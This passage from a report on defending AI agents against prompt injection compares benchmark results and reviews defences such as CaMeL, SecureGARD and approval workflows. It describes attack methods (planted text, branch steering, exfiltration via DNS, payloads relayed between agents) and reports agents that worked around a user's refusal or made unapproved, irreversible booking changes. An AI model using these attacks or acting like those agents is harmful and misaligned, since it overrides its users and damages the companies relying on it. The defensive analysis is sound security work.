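The researchers tested 13 of the models with reasoning on and with it off or set to the minimum. Most became more secure with reasoning. Only the two smallest versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, became less secure. The researchers suggest that a model has to reach a certain size before reasoning helps.

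The table shows some of the models with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Vulnerability score | Average reasoning tokens per request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 1,301 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.25 | 447 |
| GPT-5 | 0.28 | 2,528 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.31 | 377 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.31 | 1,548 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.36 | 1,402 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 3,656 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.44 | 316 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.45 | 837 |
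| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.53 | 1,692 |

The amount of reasoning is a poor guide to security across models. GPT-5 nano wrote about eight times as much as Claude Sonnet 4 and was considerably more vulnerable. Nominally similar settings also produced very different amounts of text, so "reasoning on" did not mean the same thing for every model.

Model size had no clear effect. Without reasoning, larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family, and some were less secure. With reasoning, larger models did modestly better, mostly between the smallest size and the next one up. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked ahead of the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

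Models that scored higher on an index of ordinary agent tasks were generally harder to attack. But the two most capable models, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security.

The correlation doesn't show that capability caused the difference. More capable models may also have had more security training. Models available only through their developer's service may have extra filters, while the researchers tested open models without any. The trend over time was slight, and the researchers advise caution because the models they tested were released within a short period.

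The confidence intervals show how much a score might change if the same attacks ran again, but not how much it would change with other attacks. To examine this, the researchers used a language model to adapt the attacks to ten new scenarios. The new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.75 with the original, where 1 would mean an identical order. When they adapted those attacks back to the original scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. The order therefore depends partly on the wording of the attacks.

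### The Agent Red Teaming competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reached a less encouraging conclusion about reasoning. It describes the Agent Red Teaming competition, the contest that drew 1.8 million attacks. Gray Swan AI ran it in March and April 2025, and almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking agents in 44 simulated jobs. They could hold long conversations with an agent or plant text in material it read.

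Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The difference was largest when the attacker wanted a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised purchase or data change, with rates of 36.8% and 4.2%.

The organisers found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between security and capability, which they measured with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o, but not proportionally more secure.

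The organisers' evidence on reasoning is thin, and they call it inconclusive. Switching on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more secure, but extra reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons, was no more secure than Gemini models that don't, though those models differ in other ways too.

### Why the two studies disagree

The b³ finding on reasoning conflicts less with the competition's than Bazinska and colleagues suggest when they call the two contradictory. Both studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and neither found that reasoning made it less secure. The competition's result for o3-mini compares more reasoning with less, while b³ mainly compares some reasoning with little or none. Both results could be right if most of the security benefit comes from the first stretch of reasoning. Similarly, OpenAI's human testers saw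 little difference between the top three reasoning levels against attack prompts found elsewhere.

Differences in how the attacks were developed may explain part of the disagreement. For b³, the researchers chose attacks with high average scores on seven models, four of which had no reasoning mode. Such attacks may work particularly well on models that don't reason, in which case b³ would overstate how much reasoning helps against an attacker who adapts to it. In the competition, participants could revise their attacks against each model, including those that reasoned.

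The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When Bazinska and colleagues chose attacks in several other ways, the ranking of models stayed much the same. But the benefit from reasoning could have shrunk without changing the ranking, and they don't report it separately for each set of attacks. The competition's Gemini comparison also used a fixed collection of attacks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't in the original contest.

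The b³ test also covers only one model output, while attackers in the competition could continue over several turns. Reasoning might help a model reject a single suspicious request but fail to stop a gradual series of harmless-looking ones. Longer tasks can also include more tool calls, the situation in which Wu and colleagues found that reasoning did harm. Neither study tested the same attacks in both single steps and full tasks, so this explanation is plausible but has no direct support.

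For an attack that needs several steps, Bazinska and colleagues propose scoring the chain of snapshots by its lowest score. If two necessary steps succeed 50% and 40% of the time, the attack can succeed at most 40% of the time, and only 20% if the steps are independent. The lowest score is therefore only an upper limit for that route, and an attacker may have others.

Repeated attempts can also hide a real benefit of reasoning. Suppose reasoning halves the success rate of each attack attempt from 10% to 5%. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is above 99% in both cases. The competition's success rates after 100 queries per task were close to 100% for most models, so they are poorly suited to detecting such differences.

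Both studies found that more capable models tended to be somewhat more secure, and their results differ mainly in how strong this link is. They used different measures of capability, and a test of agent tasks may be a better indicator of how well a model follows instructions than a test of science questions.

### Later evidence from the Arena

Dziemian and colleagues again compared attack success with GPQA scores in the Arena, Gray Swan's later contest on indirect injection. Models with higher GPQA scores tended to be more secure ($r = -0.31$, $p = 0.3$), but if there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time.

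This result is weak evidence in either direction. With 13 models, a 95% interval runs from about $-0.74$ to $0.29$, so the relationship could be strongly protective or slightly harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

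Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were more secure in the contest. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku. The organisers switched reasoning off for most models, including Opus and Sonnet, but Haiku ran with it on. Extra reasoning can't explain why Opus and Sonnet did better, and Haiku's reasoning may even have narrowed the gap. In b³, Haiku was more secure than Sonnet, so the ranking within one family can change with the test.

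The Arena's one direct comparison favours reasoning. When the organisers reran successful attacks from the contest, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without. The thinking version resisted more attacks even though some came from people who had beaten it during the contest. But Moonshot, the developer, released the two versions as separate models, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. The organisers also ran each attack only once.

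### Newer models in FrontierBreach

PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, so the FrontierBreach results show how much models can differ at the same nominal setting, but not what happens when a company changes that setting. The table compares pairs of models from the same developer.

| Developer | Earlier or lighter model | Success rate | Later or larger model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
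| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 38.6% | Muse Wonder | 15.2% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max | 30.5% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | GLM-5.3 | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | 49.5% | V4-Pro | 51.4% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |

The first three pairs fit the idea that newer, more capable models are harder to hijack. The differences for Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek are too small to support a conclusion. In Moonshot's pair, however, the newer Kimi model is considerably more vulnerable. That gap could partly be chance if the five runs of each test case usually gave the same result.

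The 58-point fall between two Grok releases looks more like the effect of new security training or safeguards than of a general gain in ability, but the benchmark can't separate these causes. As in b³, larger models weren't reliably more secure. Beam 1.0, which has 501 billion parameters according to its full name, had an attack success rate of 72.9%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had a rate of 30.0%, lower than the earlier Inkling's 39.0%.

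### What a buyer can infer

A company that already uses a reasoning model has some grounds for leaving reasoning on when the agent reads outside text. The case is strongest when the instructions are clear and the model isn't one of the smallest. The case for paying for the highest setting is weaker, since the benefit may level off. If the agent can call tools while it reasons, the company should test whether more reasoning leads to more unsafe calls.

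A security test result also applies only to the reasoning effort setting used in the test. If a vendor tested an agent at medium effort, a company that switches to low effort to save money can't assume the result still holds. It should ask for results at the setting it will use, or run the tests itself.

Buyers choosing between models should look for security tests of those specific models. Size and price are poor substitutes. General capability is a slightly better guide, but b³, Moonshot's pair and the wide differences in the Arena show that it can easily mislead.

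### An experiment that would settle the question

Dziemian and colleagues plan to run models with and without thinking in their next contest. A fuller experiment would run models from several developers at four or five effort settings each, with the same tools and tasks. The tasks would range from single steps to complete jobs, such as handling a refund from the first email to the payment. The researchers would record harmful actions, completed tasks and how much reasoning the model actually wrote.

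Attackers would need to develop new attacks at each reasoning setting without knowing which one they faced, as OpenAI's human testers did. Otherwise, the test might only show that reasoning defeats attacks written for models that don't reason. Researchers should also replay a fixed set of attacks at every setting. If reasoning stopped the fixed attacks but not the new ones, that would support the idea that attack selection explains much of the benefit in b³.

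Researchers could separate the effects of reasoning effort and security training by training two copies of an open model, one with examples of attacks and one without, and testing both at every effort setting. If reasoning helped only the first copy, McDonald and colleagues' explanation would apply to planted text as well as to images.

The experiment would need about 430 independent attempts at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 10% to 5%, using the usual 5% significance threshold. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, closer to the rates for the best models in the Arena, it would need about 4,700. Attempts on the same task tend to have similar results, so the actual numbers needed would be higher, and adding more tasks would help more than repeating the same few.

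## Which defences limit the damage

A company can add a defence at each stage of an attack. Training, marking and filtering are meant to stop the model from following planted text. The other defences limit the damage when it does. The table lists them in roughly the order they apply during an attack.

| Defence | What it works from | What it blocks | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
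| Training the model to rank instructions | Examples of conflicting instructions | Many known attacks | Attacks revised until they work | Some refusals of legitimate requests |
| Marking and filtering | The outside text | Crude or familiar attacks | Reworded attacks, plain falsehoods | False alarms, extra processing |
| Fixing the plan first | The user's request and the list of tools | New actions suggested by outside text | False values inside planned actions | Tasks that depend on what the agent finds |
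| Tracking where data came from | A record of each value's source | Untrusted values in risky tool calls | Mislabelled sources, misleading prose | Rejection of legitimate tasks |
| Limiting tools and credentials | The task and the person asking | Actions the task doesn't need | Misuse of permitted actions | Set-up work, a less capable agent |
| Restricting outward channels | The destination of each message or request | Leaks by known routes | Overlooked routes, permitted recipients | Broken links and blocked sites |
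| Human approval | A description of the proposed action | Actions the reviewer recognises as wrong | Anything the reviewer overlooks | Time and attention |
| Logging and reversal | A record of what the agent did | Repeat attacks, losses that someone can undo | Leaked secrets | Storing sensitive text, delaying payments |

### Training, marking and filtering

Model developers write training examples in which the system prompt, the user and a retrieved document give conflicting instructions, then reward the model for obeying the most trusted source. A company that buys the model gets this protection without changing its agent, and leaving the model's reasoning on usually adds a little more. But attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites success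 rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in programming tasks of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

A company can also mark outside text, for example by wrapping it in tags, and tell the model to treat it as data. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers this worthwhile, and it costs almost nothing. A filter can remove or block suspicious text before the model reads it, but it may also block a harmless document, such as a security article that quotes an attack. David C warns against relying on filters that look for known phrases, which miss reworded attacks.

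### Attacks designed for the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences that used prompting, training or filtering to stop prompt injection or jailbreaks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using programs that repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and improved it. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

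One defence repeated the user's request after the outside text, to remind the model of its real task. A fixed set of attacks rarely succeeded against it, but attacks adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time. One adapted attack presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could help the user, so repeating the user's request did little to stop it.

A fixed set of attacks is still useful for comparing defences under the same conditions, checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness, and measuring how much a defence interferes with ordinary work. Any attack that succeeds reveals a weakness, but a defence that stops the whole set may still fail against a new attack written by someone who knows how the defence works.

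Many later defences leave the final decision to ordinary code, which an attacker can't persuade. Researchers have done less to improve the tests. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of these newer defences have also been tested mainly against fixed attacks, though some designers have tried to break their own systems.

A small test of this kind examined Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. The test used AgentDojo, which includes other office tasks besides the banking ones mentioned earlier. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

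This is encouraging but weak evidence. The agent ran on a small model, and the researchers tried only one adapted attack, which disguised the harmful action as routine. The disguise may have made the attack less persuasive to the agent. The protection also reduced ordinary task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the system called a language model about 15 times as often, mainly to write and update the rules. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building tools on the same principle.

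### The NCSC's view and the designers' reply

David C doubted in December 2025 that anyone would ever fully remove prompt injection, and he concludes that no product can eliminate the risk. He advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and not to use a language model if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Designers of architectural defences mostly accept that the model itself will stay vulnerable, but they think a company can still guarantee some limits on the whole system. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) argue in *Conflux* that such a guarantee has to come from outside the model. Suppose an agent reads a text written by a manager with authority over a payment, and an identical text written by an outsider. A defence that checks only the text must make the same decision in both cases, so it will either allow the outsider's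 payment or refuse the manager's. The surrounding software can tell the cases apart if it records who wrote the text.

Their rule allows an action only if everyone who influenced it has permission to take it. If $D$ is the recorded set of people and agents whose text influenced action $a$, and $P(u,a)$ means that $u$ has permission for $a$, then

$$\text{allow}(a) \iff D \neq \varnothing \ \text{ and } \ P(u,a) \text{ for every } u \in D$$

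David C similarly recommends that an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent that reads a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule prevents this kind of unauthorised action, provided the records include every source that influenced the model. A missing or wrong label breaks the guarantee. They don't claim that agents remain useful under the rule, and their AgentDojo runs covered only tasks that read information, so it is unclear how much legitimate work the rule would block. A customer has no authority to issue refunds, for example, so a strict version would block every refund that a customer's message had influenced. The company would have to define what each customer may have the agent do, such as refunding their own order up to a limit.

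### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything from outside. It uses two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs the plan and checks the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a request to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting:

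1. A planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools, and writes a short program. The program reads the chat, extracts Bob's address and sends the message. The planning model never sees the chat.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the chat messages.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, receives the messages and returns an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may see it.
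5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the values and their labels against the company's rules.

If an attacker writes in the chat that the agent should also send out a password, the reading model may be misled by the instruction but can't act on it, because the program has no step for sending passwords. The attacker could still get the reading model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A rule against sending to addresses taken from untrusted text would block the message, but it would also do so if the address really were Bob's.

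The main trade-off in tracking data is between blocking attacks and completing ordinary tasks. *SPA* (2026) tested tracking on another system that fixes the plan first. Four of 949 attacks succeeded without tracking and none with it, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The tracking check stopped about half of all runs, typically because a tool was about to use a value from untrusted text.

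Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. One of their rules forbids the program from sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text. If the program breaks a rule, the planning model gets an explanation and can try again. The check may reject some safe programs because it has to account for every path a program could take.

### CaMeL's results and its multi-agent successor

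According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% without a defence, and stopped every attack it was designed to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a weakness when several CaMeL agents worked together. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants. The applicant database contained an attacker's instruction. The database agent and the coordinating agent kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent copied the summary, including the instruction, into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

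Multi-CaMeL, the successor to CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output. It was tested on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Set-up | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Average of all five models |
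|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 36.1% | 24.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The GPT-5.5 result is no evidence for or against multi-CaMeL, because the attacks had already failed without it. The results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more informative, because every attack that succeeded with separate CaMeL agents passed through a request between agents, which is the route multi-CaMeL closes. The test included no rules on values, so the zero success rates come from fixing the plans and separating the channels.

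On a second benchmark, with 112 industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and 13.4 points for the strongest two. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively. Stronger models seem to cope better with writing a program before they have seen the data.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

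Outside text can still influence which of the planned actions the program takes. If a program pays a claim when the reading model classifies it as valid and rejects it otherwise, an attacker only needs to make the claim look valid. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering.

The design also protects an agent's judgements much less than its actions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent can't rank products or assess evidence without reading untrusted text. CaMeL would therefore do little about the false antivirus review or the distorted supplier report described earlier. Its designers also showed that private data could leak indirectly, for example by affecting whether a program fails.

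Some tasks don't allow a fixed plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that the method fails when the outside text itself sets out the actions to take. This applies to the earlier example of an employee who wants an agent to "deal with the requests in this email".

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and plans the agent's actions from it. That suits an employee's assistant, but in a support chat the user is a stranger who may be trying to cheat the company. A company that uses CaMeL for support has to write the plan itself and treat the customer's message as untrusted.

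The design also works best with tools whose inputs have clear meanings, such as a payment's recipient and amount. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two architectural defences to a programming agent that types free-form commands. A simplified check based on CaMeL barely changed the attack success rate. Rules based on Progent cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with completion data. Only one of the added defences measurably improved security, and it worked on the model itself. *INFUSE* didn't test the full CaMeL system, but its results suggest that simplified versions may not provide the same guarantees.

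### SecureGARD

SecureGARD (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each tool call against rules about what must be true before the call can run. It classes each call as ready, waiting or forbidden. In the paper's example, a user wants to send a payroll file to Dora, but an attacker has planted an email containing their own address and a claim that it has been verified. The system doesn't accept an email as proof, so the call has to wait while the agent looks Dora up in the contacts. Because the addresses don't match, the system blocks the call.

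No attack on AgentDojo succeeded with any of the five backbone models tested. Completion of ordinary tasks ranged from 23.4% to 61.4%, depending on the model. For two of the models, Xiong and colleagues also tested other defences:

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: attacks succeeded | Qwen3.8-Flash: tasks completed | Qwen3.8-Flash: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 27.3% | 87.3% | 2.8% |
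| Tool filter | 59.5% | 9.0% | 53.1% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 45.3% | 10.3% | 67.3% | 2.5% |
| DRIFT | 57.3% | 2.3% | 65.7% | 0.4% |
| CaMeL | 30.3% | 0.7% | 29.1% | 0.0% |
| SecureGARD | 58.8% | 0.0% | 61.4% | 0.0% |

The tool filter gives the agent only some of the tools, while DRIFT uses changing rules and removes injected text. On these figures, SecureGARD best balances security and task completion for GPT-4o-mini. The choice is harder for Qwen3.8-Flash, because SecureGARD prevents the remaining 2.8% of attacks but lowers task completion by about 26 percentage points.

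CaMeL did much worse here than in its designers' test. Its performance depends heavily on the choice of model and the set-up, because it needs a model that can write correct programs and a description of what each tool returns. Researchers who compare their own system with a rival's may also set up the rival's less carefully.

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that zero successful attacks is not an absolute guarantee. They tested SecureGARD against the benchmark's standard attacks, not new ones designed to beat it. Even if the 477 attacks were a random sample of those a company would face, the true success rate could be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. Running each attack with four random seeds gave 1,908 runs but added no new attacks.

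The agent also carried out an action that served the attacker in 26 of the 477 runs with GPT-4o-mini. None of those actions completed the benchmark's attack goal, but they might have met a lesser one. The researchers developed some of SecureGARD's rules from AgentDojo tasks, which the test appears to have included. That overlap can't explain the zeros on two other benchmarks, which played no part in developing the rules. On the harder of these, however, the agent completed only 20.0% of ordinary tasks with one model and 26.7% with the other.

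### Limiting tools and the Rule of Two

A company can reduce the possible damage before an agent starts by giving it only the tools and data the task needs. It also has to limit what the agent can do with each tool. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions it may take there. For example, a support agent may need the refund tool without needing the ability to refund any order to any card.

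Permissions can also change during a task. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a monitor that withdraws some tools once the agent has read untrusted text and restores them in a fresh session. The monitor can also check requests against a list of allowed payees. However, an agent may lose a tool just when it needs that tool to act on a legitimate document.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: (A) reading untrustworthy input, (B) accessing sensitive systems or private data, and (C) changing something or communicating with the outside.

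If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work without supervision, such as human approval. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A, or work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

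An agent can also change its combination of properties partway through a task. A research agent might search the web first, then lose its outside connections before it opens internal files. Text from a hostile page could still influence its report, but the agent would have no direct way to send the files out.

The rule is easy to remember and doesn't depend on detecting attacks. But its property C covers powers as different as sending a calendar invitation and moving a million dollars. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers.

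### Restricting outward channels

To stop data theft, a company can let the agent send data only to approved destinations. Blocking a website is not enough if the agent can still send email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that planted text can make an agent put confidential data in a plausible message and send it through a permitted channel.

Filters on the agent's output often leave a route open. Salesforce's link filter, for example, did not stop SalesBleed from sending data through DNS lookups. Meta suggests letting an agent open only web addresses that a trusted source returned, never ones it has constructed, a restriction much like OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak. The agent then can't fill in a search form by building its own link. None of these controls helps when the attacker is the customer who receives the agent's replies.

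### Human approval and approval fatigue

A person can catch a wrong payment that every automatic check has allowed, but only if they examine the request. People who are asked to approve many requests tend to stop examining them, which security researchers call approval fatigue.

Most of the evidence on human approval comes from programming agents, which often ask for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that in a more direct test by Anthropic, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

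An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support a product that replaces most manual approvals with a classifier, and an attacker may be able to fool a classifier too.

Independent studies also found problems with relying on user approval. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents, before an experiment, how they dealt with permission requests. Three said they read them carefully, while 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear.

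Companies can ask people to approve an agent's actions less often and give them more information each time. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show only the raw command on a single line. A useful approval request for a refund would show the amount, the recipient, the customer's refund history and the rule that sent the case to a person. The code around the agent should supply these facts, not the agent itself.

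A company can also ask a person to approve a whole plan instead of every step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may often have rejected plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual requests.

The company also has to stop the agent from working around a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. The company's code should therefore block the outcome the person refused as well as the specific command. For example, if the person refuses a payment to an account, the code should block any payment to that account.

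### Logging and reversal

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean keeping the model's full input and output along with every tool call. Attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. These logs will contain customers' messages and other private data, so the company has to protect them and decide how long to keep them.

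A log limits the damage only if someone acts on it in time. A shop can hold an unusual refund for 24 hours and cancel it if the log shows something wrong, although honest customers will wait a day longer. A company can also restore a changed record from a backup. Nobody can recall customer data after an attacker has copied it, so logging is a much weaker defence against data theft than against a wrong payment.

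### A refund agent with its limits in code

Suppose an online shop lets an agent refund damaged goods. The model can propose a refund by giving an order number and an amount. Before any money moves, ordinary code takes the customer's identity from the login session, never from the chat, and confirms that the order belongs to that customer. Meta's account recovery tool lacked a working check of this kind. The code also refuses any refund above $100 or above the price paid, and sends larger claims to a person.

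Even if an attacker convinces the model that they are the shop's manager, they now can't get $5,000. They also can't get a refund on a stranger's order by quoting its number. The table shows some of the attacks that remain.

| Remaining attack | Why the two checks allow it | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| A customer says that a working kettle is broken | The order is theirs and the amount is small | Require the kettle back, or check the customer's history |
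| A customer talks the agent into an exception to the returns policy | The code checks the amount, not the reason | Put deadlines and excluded goods in code |
| Someone logs in with a stolen password and asks for the refund on another card | The session belongs to the real customer | Pay refunds only to the original card |
| One person makes many $90 claims from many accounts | Each claim is below the limit | Limit the total per customer and per day |
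| Planted text in a courier's note triggers a refund nobody asked for | The order and the amount are valid | Require the customer to press a button outside the chat |
| Planted text makes the agent send a phishing link | The reply doesn't use the refund tool | Remove links the shop hasn't approved |

CaMeL wouldn't stop a customer from getting a refund by falsely claiming that a kettle arrived damaged. Its plan might be to classify the complaint and issue a refund if the goods arrived damaged. The lie would then trigger a legitimate step in that plan. A human support worker could fall for the same lie, so the shop needs evidence from outside the conversation.

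Even with a limit on each refund, an attacker with 1,000 accounts could take up to $100,000 in $100 refunds. If the shop also stops automatic refunds once they reach $2,000 in a day, it can lose at most $2,000 a day through the tool. But the attacker could then use up the allowance every morning, leaving honest customers to wait for a person to handle their refunds.

The shop also has to choose a limit that doesn't send staff more claims than they can review. If it receives 500 claims a day and 4% exceed a $100 limit, staff review 20. If it lowers the limit to $30 and 40% of claims exceed it, they review 200. A lower limit reduces the loss from each wrongful automatic refund, but the added work makes reviewers more likely to approve claims without reading them.

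## What to assess before deployment

To set limits like the refund agent's, a company needs to know what its agent reads, what the agent can do and which failures would do the most damage. The nine steps below establish this. The first three require only records and conversations with staff, so a company can reject a bad design before it pays for any testing.

| Step | What the company produces | Reason to stop |
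|---|---|---|
| 1. List every input | Each source of text and everyone who can write to it | Nobody knows who can write to a source |
| 2. List data, actions and outward channels | Everything the agent can read, change or send, including through other agents | The agent has access that its task doesn't explain |
| 3. Write down the worst outcomes | The worst result of each combination of input and action, and whether anyone could undo it | Only the model's good behaviour prevents an outcome the company couldn't bear |
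| 4. Decide what the agent may do alone | A list of actions that are automatic, need approval or are forbidden | Staff don't have time to review the approvals properly |
| 5. Assign an identity and rights | A separate account for the agent, with a named owner and credentials that expire | The agent can work only under an employee's login |
| 6. Choose a model | Test results on similar tasks, at the settings the company will use | No candidate does the task well and resists attack |
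| 7. Attack the whole system | A record of what skilled attackers tried and achieved | An attack causes an outcome that the company ruled out in step 3 |
| 8. Repeat ordinary tasks | Error rates over many runs | Serious errors get past the checks |
| 9. Launch in stages | Limits for each stage, monitoring, a shutdown and a way to reverse actions | Nobody has tried the shutdown or the reversal |

When a company finds a reason to stop, it should change the design or drop the feature, then repeat the steps the change affects.

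A task may not need an agent. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand recommend considering simpler solutions first, including dropping a low-value process.

Step 3 covers what could happen but not how likely it is, because a company rarely knows how many of its inputs are hostile and so can't reliably estimate its expected loss. The company can still write "a thief receives a $40,000 payment and the bank can't recover it", then check what would prevent that.

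In step 4, the people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval. The five countries' agencies advise against leaving this decision to the agent, because an attacker who controlled the agent could have it decide that no approval was needed.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published for NIST, the US standards agency, sets out ten principles relevant to step 5. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. If it uses an employee's login instead, an investigator can't tell from the records which of them made a payment. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should leave a record of its actions that it can't alter.

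Steps 6 and 7 need different tests. Threat snapshots, which test a single step, are a quick way to compare models. However, they don't test the surrounding code, which contained the faults behind the Instagram takeovers and part of EchoLeak.

An incident in Australia in August 2026 shows why a company should test whether it can undo an agent's actions before launch. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The user had approved neither action, and the article mentions no attacker.

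The assessment also goes out of date. In a scenario from the five countries' guidance, an organisation checks its procurement agent's permissions only at launch, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. A company should therefore repeat the relevant steps whenever it changes the model, adds a tool or source, or lets another system use the agent's output.

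### What a clean test result means

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability $p$, and $n$ independent attempts all fail. The chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. To find the 95% upper bound, set that chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 attempted attacks with no successes, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, about ten attacks would succeed if the agent read 1,000 hostile documents. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

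One success in 300 attempts raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. The estimate changes little, but a single success may reveal a method that an attacker could use repeatedly. The company should examine every success, however low the overall rate.

Repeating the same attack adds less information than trying a new one. If testers run each attack $m$ times and the results of those runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the $n$ attempts are worth roughly

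$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

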